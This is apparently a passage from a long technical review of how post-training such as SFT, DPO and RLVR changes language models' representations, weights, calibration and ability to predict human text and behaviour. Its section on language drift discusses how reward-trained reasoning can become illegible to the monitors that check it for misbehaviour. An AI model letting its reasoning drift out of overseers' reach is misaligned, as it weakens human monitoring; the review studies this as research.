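The spectrum of the activations shows how many directions a model makes use of. Researchers record activation vectors for thousands of texts, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix give the variance along each principal direction. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

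exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6.

Similarity measures compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close in the other. Researchers can also compare the weights directly to see which ones training changed. These methods do not test coherence, since a model could keep all its features and still relate them to one another wrongly.

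### Formatting features in a small mathematics model

Separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn different dictionaries, so a feature in one has no fixed counterpart in another. Du, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with 600 steps of GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints, including the original model. They then trained a single SAE on activations from all the checkpoints. Its dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They measured each feature's drift as the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last.

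Most of the drift occurred in roughly ten features and was concentrated near the output. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, at the end of the network. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. The features that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text.

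The reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, such as a pair of tags. Du and colleagues therefore distinguished strict accuracy, which requires the wrapper, from lenient accuracy, which ignores it. To test whether the amplified features caused the improvement, they added those features' directions to the original model's activations without changing its weights, a technique called steering.

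| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Share of responses with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of responses that use the required wrapper. Reinforcement learning raised that share nearly sixfold but barely changed lenient accuracy, so most of the gain in strict accuracy came from using the wrapper. On these figures, steering reproduced the entire gain, although the paper's summary gives a figure of around 80%. The confidence intervals imply a test set of about 120 problems, so steering's apparent lead over reinforcement learning is two problems. Doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero.

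Accuracy plateaued early because the learning rate was falling. Another 2,000 steps at a constant rate brought lenient accuracy to 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model in that test. If the test again used about 120 problems, which is consistent with these fractions, the trained model solved 13 more than the original, and part of that gain could be due to chance. The formatting features changed much sooner, with about 86% of their amplification complete after 50 steps.

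A comparison with prompting also suggests that formatting explains only part of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%.

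Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than 0.01. But boosting the arithmetic features in the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model kept these features active while it wrote its answer, but in the original model they faded. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already begin, which boosting a few features by a constant amount cannot reproduce.

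The method could miss new features because the dictionary left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained before training and 54% after it. The drift measurements also came only from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they report no results from it. They found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, although removing features from those models gave inconclusive results.

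### Expansion and compression of representations

Effective rank includes variation that an SAE's dictionary leaves out. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) tracked it throughout the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed while the learning rate was rising, and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Finally, variance concentrated in the dominant directions again, and accuracy on factual questions rose sharply.

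In a simplified model, Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases only when some tokens were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Both conditions hold for ordinary language models. The simplified model first separates common tokens from one another, which expands the representation, and later has to fit rare tokens into directions already in use.

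The developers of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned it in three stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones in a fixed dataset, and finished with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more competition problems within 16 attempts than it had before that stage, but fewer within 256.

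These results do not establish that mode-covering objectives expand representations and mode-seeking ones compress them. Pretraining minimises forward KL throughout, yet it produced both expansion and compression. DPO has the same ideal optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it expanded the representation, as SFT did. The three stages also used different data and always came in the same order, so the effect of any one objective cannot be separated out from this one training pipeline. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

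A lower effective rank does not imply that a model has lost knowledge. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. Much of what the model needed was evidently in directions with little variance, which have little effect on effective rank.

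### Which weights change

Weight comparisons require only the published models, so they can include much larger training runs. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Their largest case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In two smaller models, repeating the training but updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced nearly the same model.

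However, the source of the training data mattered more than the method. The table shows the share of weights that stayed the same. Data count as close to the model if the model generated them or had already been trained on them with SFT.

| Method | Data close to the model | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.4% to 91.2% | 6.8% |
| DPO | 81.4% | 6.8% to 7.7% |

The pattern is consistent with the finding that on-policy data make forgetting easier to avoid, although the rows compare different models. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

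Some of this apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format so imprecise that neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. Rounding can erase smaller changes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in their comparison and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. But most of the apparent stability vanished when they raised the learning rate enough for small updates to survive rounding. Many weights that seem unchanged have therefore probably received updates too small to store.

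The positions of the larger changes are more informative than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter network by reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, for any two of these models, about 58% of the weights that changed in either one changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning tended to change weights other than the principal weights, which contribute most to a weight matrix's strongest directions. It hardly changed the strength or orientation of those directions, whereas SFT altered both. The same contrast appeared when SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and reached similar accuracy in mathematics.

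Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure that pretraining leaves in the weights. To test this, they rotated the internal coordinates of some layers without changing the network's outputs, then repeated the reinforcement learning. In the rotated layers, the overlap with the original run's changes fell to chance, while in the other layers it remained high. In another experiment, training only the principal weights worked worst, while training roughly 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, worked nearly as well as training all of them.

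Comparing weights reveals little about world models. The rotation changed a layer's weights greatly without affecting what the network computed, and small changes can have large effects if they all push the model towards the same behaviour. Stable weights are therefore evidence of limited change, but not proof that the model's internal map stayed the same.

### Drift in behaviour and representations

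Measuring behaviour and activations in the same models addresses part of this problem. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They then measured how much unrelated behaviour changed, including refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and agreeing with a user's mistaken views. The average change was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. SFT raised scores about as often as it lowered them, so its larger average change does not by itself indicate harm.

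For seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, Elcock and colleagues also compared activations on pairs of contrasting examples. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two sides of a contrast, they measured

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after fine-tuning / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before fine-tuning

SFT lowered this ratio below 1 for several concepts, bringing the two sides closer together. RLVR mostly left the distance unchanged. Changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. Some correlations were negative, so a smaller distance did not always accompany worse behaviour. The ratio also does not account for how widely individual examples scatter around their averages, which affects how easily the model can separate the two sides.

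In two of the models, adding a strong KL penalty to SFT reduced the average behavioural change from 4.68 to 2.29 points and moved the distances back towards their original values. Much of the difference between SFT and RLVR may therefore come from how close each method keeps the model to its starting point. During SFT, some behavioural scores moved away from their original values and then partly returned, while the activations kept moving further away.

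### Sharper visual representations

Results from multimodal models, which connect a vision encoder to a language model, suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model more about its input than SFT does, even though it changes the model less. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) built such models from SigLIP2 encoders and Qwen2.5 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. After the same initial training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model with SFT and another with DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning.

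They then detached the vision encoders and tested them separately. Linear probes classified ImageNet photographs more accurately when the encoder had been trained with DPO, by 1.83 percentage points in one combination of encoder and language model and by 1.96 in another. Probes for labelling the parts of an image also did better, by 1.08 points for one encoder. The DPO-trained encoders also scored higher on a measure of similarity to separate language models. In the complete models, DPO's advantage was largest on tasks that depended on seeing detail. With one encoder, it was 4.2 points on reading text and charts but marginal on questions that depended mainly on background knowledge.

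Both methods used the same 20,000 images and questions, but DPO learned from a preferred and a rejected answer to each question, while SFT learned only from the preferred one. In one example, both answers begin by confirming that there are curtains on the window, but the preferred answer describes them as floral and the rejected one as white. SFT raises the probability of every word in the preferred answer, including many that the language model could guess without the image. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so their shared opening cancels out and the training signal comes from the description of the curtains. Gradient maps also showed that DPO concentrated its updates on the relevant parts of the image more than SFT did.

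Song and colleagues acknowledge that giving SFT access to negative examples would make the comparison fairer. They also tested GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the same number of steps and other settings as SFT. GRPO's encoder scored 53.9% on ImageNet and 35.5% on labelling parts of images, compared with 52.0% and 33.7% for SFT, so the advantage is not unique to DPO. But GRPO, like DPO, learns from wrong answers. Without the starting model's scores, it is also unclear whether GRPO improved the encoder or SFT damaged it.

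These results are consistent with the finding that text models change only slightly, because a small change can still make useful information easier to read. They are evidence against the idea that training for reward necessarily makes representations cruder.

### Better use of old abilities

The dispute over whether RLVR adds new abilities mostly concerns outputs, and in particular a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If c of n sampled responses are correct, the standard estimate is

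pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva mathematics benchmark than its trained counterpart. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, introduced new ways of reasoning.

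A model can reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked some responses by hand. The base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, so lucky guesses don't explain much of its success on them.

A change in probabilities is enough to make the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 56%, because the trained model usually fails the second problem every time. It can still solve that problem, so pass@k measures what a model can find within k attempts, not the limit of what it can represent.

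Du and colleagues tested the same idea on 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most probable next token, and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 responses to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29. This is good evidence that training made existing solutions more likely. But the problems were fairly easy for the original model, whose sampled responses were correct 23.5% of the time on average. With only 29 problems, it also remains possible that the original model would fail to solve up to about 10% of newly solved problems in 64 attempts.

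Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition to a base model, a version trained by SFT, and the SFT model after further training by reinforcement learning. Each model had 640 attempts at every problem. After both kinds of training, the model solved some problems it had failed before and failed some it had solved. SFT improved pass@k overall and reinforcement learning did not, but SFT's advantage could be due to its training data, which came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

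*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model learns to solve and which it can no longer solve, in addition to its final score. Losing rare solutions matters if users can run many attempts and check the results automatically, because extra attempts help most on problems the model rarely solves.

### New abilities and longer training

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) explains why standard RLVR might struggle to improve reasoning beyond the base model's capacity. If every sampled attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. The model may still be able to solve the problem, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight of its attempts about 66% of the time.

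*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that during standard RLVR, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. It also stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Training mostly on problems that a model already solves could therefore hide gains on ones it previously could not.

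New abilities can also come from improving old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes all 20 about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising the success rate for each step to 95% raises the overall rate to 36%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now regularly solves a problem that it would usually have missed even with 256 attempts. Whether such a change counts as a new ability or an improved one depends largely on whether one measures individual steps or complete solutions.

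Longer and more varied training may matter too. Du and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, which found that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model solves. Training ran for more than 3,000 steps and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Zhu and colleagues included two of the resulting models in their weight comparison. Only 36% to 38% of these models' weights stayed the same, compared with 45% to 54% in models that started from the same network and trained only on mathematics or programming. The strongest directions in the weight matrices still changed little, so changing most of the weights did not broadly reorganise the networks.

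Most of the evidence about activations comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and much of it from short training on mathematics. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, on larger models and a wider range of tasks, and the formatting changes that dominate the first 50 steps of a small run may explain little of what reinforcement learning changes in those models. Of the models studied, DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to that scale of training, but Mukherjee and colleagues compared only its weights, not its internal representations.

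## What models gain and lose as predictors when trained to act

A language model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at predicting text that people write, the task it learned in pretraining. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li and colleagues proposed that this is a trade-off. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with chat models made from them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models came from the Llama 2 and OLMo families, which are now several generations old.

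### Chat models as predictors of text

Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprisal per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of which is always right. The chat models had higher perplexity than their base models on web text, newly published news and papers, instruction data, and conversations with assistants. The result for conversations is the most surprising, because chat models learn to produce similar text. The chat models still predicted worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from the same sources.

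Perplexity penalises overconfidence, so a model can score badly just because its probabilities are too extreme. Li and colleagues therefore also counted how many wrong tokens a model ranked above the right one at the end of a story passage. The average was 7.6 for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 10.0 for its chat version. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6. Making the chat models' probabilities less extreme would not close these gaps, because the tokens would stay in the same order.

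On their own text, the chat models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human text, however, the chat models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

The chat models also repeated the same passages across samples. Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, with sampling settings that gave both kinds of model a similar variety of short phrases. For the chat models, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of the responses to a prompt, and about a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The shared passages appeared in the same order with varied text between them, a pattern absent from the base models' responses.

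### The argument for a trade-off

Li and colleagues suggest that these shared passages help a model write long responses. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake that derails the text, a 300-token response has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A base model runs this risk because it samples from everything that might plausibly come next. An agent can reduce the risk by steering towards passages from which it can reliably continue. More generally, an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one whose next state is partly random. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity faces a trade-off, because acting requires it to make its own future predictable and predicting requires it to preserve the real uncertainty of text.

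This argument explains why chat models write narrowly, but not why they have higher perplexity on human text. A model with enough capacity could write narrowly and still predict human text well if it could tell its own text from everyone else's. One possible explanation for the higher perplexity is interference between the two skills, which share the same weights.

Linear probes on a late layer of the base and chat versions of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. They were more accurate for the chat model's activations and text than for the base model's. This may mean that chat models plan further ahead, but text full of stock passages is easier to predict from any source. Probes on the base model's activations also predicted the chat model's text better than probes on the chat model's activations predicted the base model's text.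 A baseline of the kind Garg recommends, such as how well the preceding words alone predict the later ones, would help show how much of the advantage comes from planning.

### Forecasts and choices

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, might lower predictive accuracy by erasing knowledge. It might instead leave the knowledge in place but change how the model converts it into probabilities, or change what those probabilities mean. When a base model gives a sentence a probability of 60%, that is a forecast of what someone will write, whereas an agent's 60% is how often it writes the sentence itself. If only the meaning has changed, asking the model to predict a person might be enough to restore its accuracy. If the knowledge is gone, light retraining shouldn't restore accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

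Calibration makes the difference between a forecast and a choice measurable. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated.

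Maximum likelihood helps explain why. Suppose a model gives its favourite answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the loss by

0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats per question

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should find such easy improvements, provided the model can estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, where that estimate is difficult to make.

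A reward for correct answers creates no such pressure. As in the coin example, a model gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's confidence measured by sampling is 100%, but its accuracy is 60%, even if the network still represents the true odds internally.

### Calibration after post-training

The results mostly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version with only SFT stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training with DPO made calibration significantly worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT but left models overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. These comparisons don't isolate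 the effect of the KL divergence's direction, because the methods also had different targets.

RLVR can make models very confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition problems. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a Llama model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Confident errors were most common after RLVR, at 3.83%, which was 13.7 times the base model's rate.

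*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that RLVR reduced calibration error by 5.2% on the kind of question used in training but increased it by 9.0% on other kinds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) largely corrected overconfidence by adding a calibration term to the reward, so overconfidence also depends on what the reward measures.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. They found that its probabilities rose for both right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two narrowed. This is harder to correct afterwards than a uniform rise in confidence, because a narrower gap means that the probabilities carry less information about which responses are right. A bonus for higher entropy reduced this effect. In a separate run that held entropy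 near its starting level, accuracy on competition problems kept rising and overtook ordinary GRPO's, so better reasoning does not seem to require a collapse in entropy.

Jin and colleagues also measured entropy on the prompts, which the model reads but doesn't write. It fell during training, more for competition mathematics than for unrelated instructions. The reward doesn't score the model's predictions of the prompt, so the sharpening had spread beyond the model's own text. In the older chat models, the narrowing affected only their own text. Lower entropy on prompts is an improvement if the loss also falls; otherwise, it is overconfidence. Jin and colleagues measured only the entropy, so their result doesn't show which happened.

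A model's confidence also appears to depend on whose answer it is judging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The chat format may also affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pairs of models and found that instruction tuning increased calibration error by 13.1% on average, and the formatting that marks a conversation added another 2.7%.

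### Predicting what people do

Predicting human behaviour is a harder test of whether a model has lost knowledge, because people often behave in ways that an assistant should not. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models gave to each one. Base models almost always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

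Overconfidence alone can't explain this result, because Binz and colleagues found that the model also became less accurate at guessing what a participant chose. If post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, the model's most probable response would have stayed the same, and so would its accuracy.

The loss is also limited to some kinds of prediction. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions at predicting 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The table shows how the result depended on whether the players had a shared history.

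| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices were also fairly close to it. Once players have a history, they retaliate, return favours and respond to reputations. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of rather than how people behave. They also argue that the models keep their knowledge of how people behave, because general forgetting would have worsened their predictions in every setting. This argument rules out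 a uniform loss, but a model could still predict one-shot games well after losing much of what it knew about retaliation.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were at a disadvantage in every domain they tested, which seems to conflict with such models' success on lotteries. But their transcripts contained each participant's whole session, so most predictions depended on earlier responses. They also scored models by log-likelihood, which penalises overconfidence, whereas Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which is less sensitive to it.

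A third study, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), found the same difficulty when models had to predict from a history. The models saw a few examples from a particular person or source and predicted the next one, such as someone's answer to a survey question. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in only 7. On ordinary ability tests with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The post-trained models could still use examples to work out a task, but they were worse at using them to work out who was answering. An ideal predictor would update its beliefs about that person after every response, so this weakness is closer to a defect in a world model than a change of style would be.

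### Prompting and retraining

Prompting has done little to restore predictive accuracy. When Shapira and colleagues told models to predict what a human would do, the base models still predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Casting the model as an outside observer or a selfish player made little difference. Binz and colleagues added participants' ages, nationalities and other details to the prompt, which changed the results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. If post-training has given the models a new role, a simple instruction does not seem to reverse that change.

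Retraining works much better. Sorensen and colleagues trained models by maximum likelihood on 38,800 sequences of varied human opinions, random draws and other data with many valid outputs. They usually started from base models, but in one test from instruction-tuned ones. The table shows results on tasks from sources not in the training data, averaged over three model families. Losses are relative to the third row, and lower is better in every column.

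| Starting model | Retrained | Loss on multiple choice | Loss on free text | Divergence from real distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | no | 2.62 | 1.30 | 0.228 |
| Base | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |
| Instruction-tuned | yes | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.069 |

Retraining closed most of the gap between the two starting points. The gap disappeared in the last column, which measures how closely a model's probabilities matched a known distribution, usually of human responses. Since the test tasks came from new sources, the models could not simply have memorised the right distributions. Most of the predictive ability therefore either survived instruction tuning or was easy to relearn.

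The instruction-tuned models still finished slightly behind on the other two measures, just as Li and colleagues found that retrained chat models did not fully catch up. This evidence suggests that post-training mainly changes how models use what they know, though it may also remove a little knowledge. But these tests measure predictions, so they can't show whether an internal map stayed intact throughout.

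### Language drift

RLVR usually scores only the final answer. For a prompt x, reasoning z and answer y, the probability that determines the reward is

q(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) q(y | x, z)

Any change in the reasoning that leaves this sum the same does not lower the model's reward. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how far such changes can take a model from ordinary language. They define language drift as the forward KL divergence from human language to the model's outputs, averaged over prompts. They prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift without any loss of reward. Under SFT, drift has a finite limit as long as the loss never rises, although that limit may be high if the training text is itself unusual.

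Another of their theorems states that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that keeping a model's reasoning readable, so that it can be monitored for signs of misbehaviour, may reduce performance. But their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that reasoned in plain English and was always right would have infinite drift, because it would never produce the wrong answers that people sometimes give. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable reasoning reduces performance. There is some empirical evidence that it does. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the model's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

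Sullivan and Koller looked for drift in practice by training three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, using either SFT or RLVR. Other language models then read part of the trained models' reasoning, without the question, and guessed the final answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, the guesses matched the final answer less often after RLVR than after SFT, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. Models from separate RLVR runs of the same base model were also worse at following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

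The Qwen model showed almost no drift. Before training, its first answer was already right 41% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma, and much of what it had to learn was to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model learns new behaviour rather than when training strengthens behaviour it already has. Three small models and one dataset are limited evidence for this. The SFT reasoning may also have been easier for the reading models because it imitates standard worked solutions, which they had probably seen in their own training.

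Drift makes a model worse at predicting human text, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model understands the problem less well. Sullivan and Koller cite a study of frontier models in which deleting the illegible parts of the reasoning considerably reduced performance, so those parts were apparently still useful to the model.

### Mode collapse and coherence

A model that gives nearly the same response every time can seem more unified than one whose responses vary. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* questions whether capable systems must come to pursue a single fixed goal, and a footnote asks whether mode collapse after RLHF is an example of increased coherence. A comment on a post by Gwern suggests that repeatedly reinforcing a model's own samples makes it more goal-directed but reduces its coverage.

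Mode collapse makes a model's outputs more consistent across samples, but it can make its answers to different questions contradict one another. Suppose three candidates have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of winning an election. If a calibrated model is asked separately whether each will win, it answers yes 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Its answers vary, but its probabilities add up to one. If training sharpens each answer to the more likely option, the model answers no every time for all three candidates, which implies that nobody will win. The network might still represent the correct odds internally, so the contradiction would not show that its world model had become incoherent.

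A model that answers consistently across samples of the same prompt may still answer differently when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) measured what share of the variation in a model's answers came from paraphrasing the question, which should not affect the answer. The share was consistently larger for Llama 2's chat model than for its base model. The chat model's answers did not necessarily vary more overall, because sharpening can raise this share by removing variation within each wording.

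A model can also be consistent because it ignores relevant information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) presented 20 decisions to several models and then added context that favoured a different choice. A base Llama model had no overall leaning at the start, while post-training created strong defaults. The added context reversed the default in 25.0% of cases for a GPT model and 1.7% for a Claude model. A default that rarely changes could reflect either a well-founded judgement or a failure to take the new facts into account.

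Sharpening sometimes makes a model more reliable. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school arithmetic problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many individual samples were wrong. Always giving the most common answer would remove most of the errors without changing what the model has learned about arithmetic.

Mode collapse therefore makes a model's outputs more consistent, but it is not evidence of a more coherent world model. Of the Manhattan taxi networks, for example, the one that reliably produced the shortest routes had the less usable map. Researchers could check for a change in coherence directly by running Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction tests on the same model before and after post-training.

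## Training agents to predict their environment

An agent can learn to predict its environment while it learns to act. A language model that works in a computer terminal gets a reply to every command, such as a list of files or an error message. Developers usually train the model only to choose commands that earn reward, but they can also train it to predict the replies.

### Predicting the terminal's replies

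A training transcript alternates between the model's commands (actions) and the terminal's replies (observations). The network computes a probability for every token in the transcript, but the reinforcement learning loss covers only the action tokens. This masking makes sense for the reward, because the model didn't write the replies and shouldn't be rewarded or penalized for them. However, it wastes most of the information in a failed attempt. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no signal from the reward, even though the transcripts record what each command did.

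Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, put the replies back into the loss:

L = L_GRPO(actions) + λ L_env

L_env = −(1/N) Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the terminal output tokens, N is the number of observation tokens and λ sets the weight of the second term. The network already computes these probabilities in the forward pass it needs for the actions, so ECHO requires no extra attempts, teacher or second forward pass.

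Let P(o | h, a) be the true distribution of replies o after history h and command a. L_env equals the entropy of the replies plus KL(P || q), both averaged over the histories and commands that the agent produces. The KL is forward and the data is on-policy, as in distillation with student-written prefixes, except that the environment replaces the teacher. An agent can therefore be mode-covering in its predictions of replies while being mode-seeking in its choice of commands.

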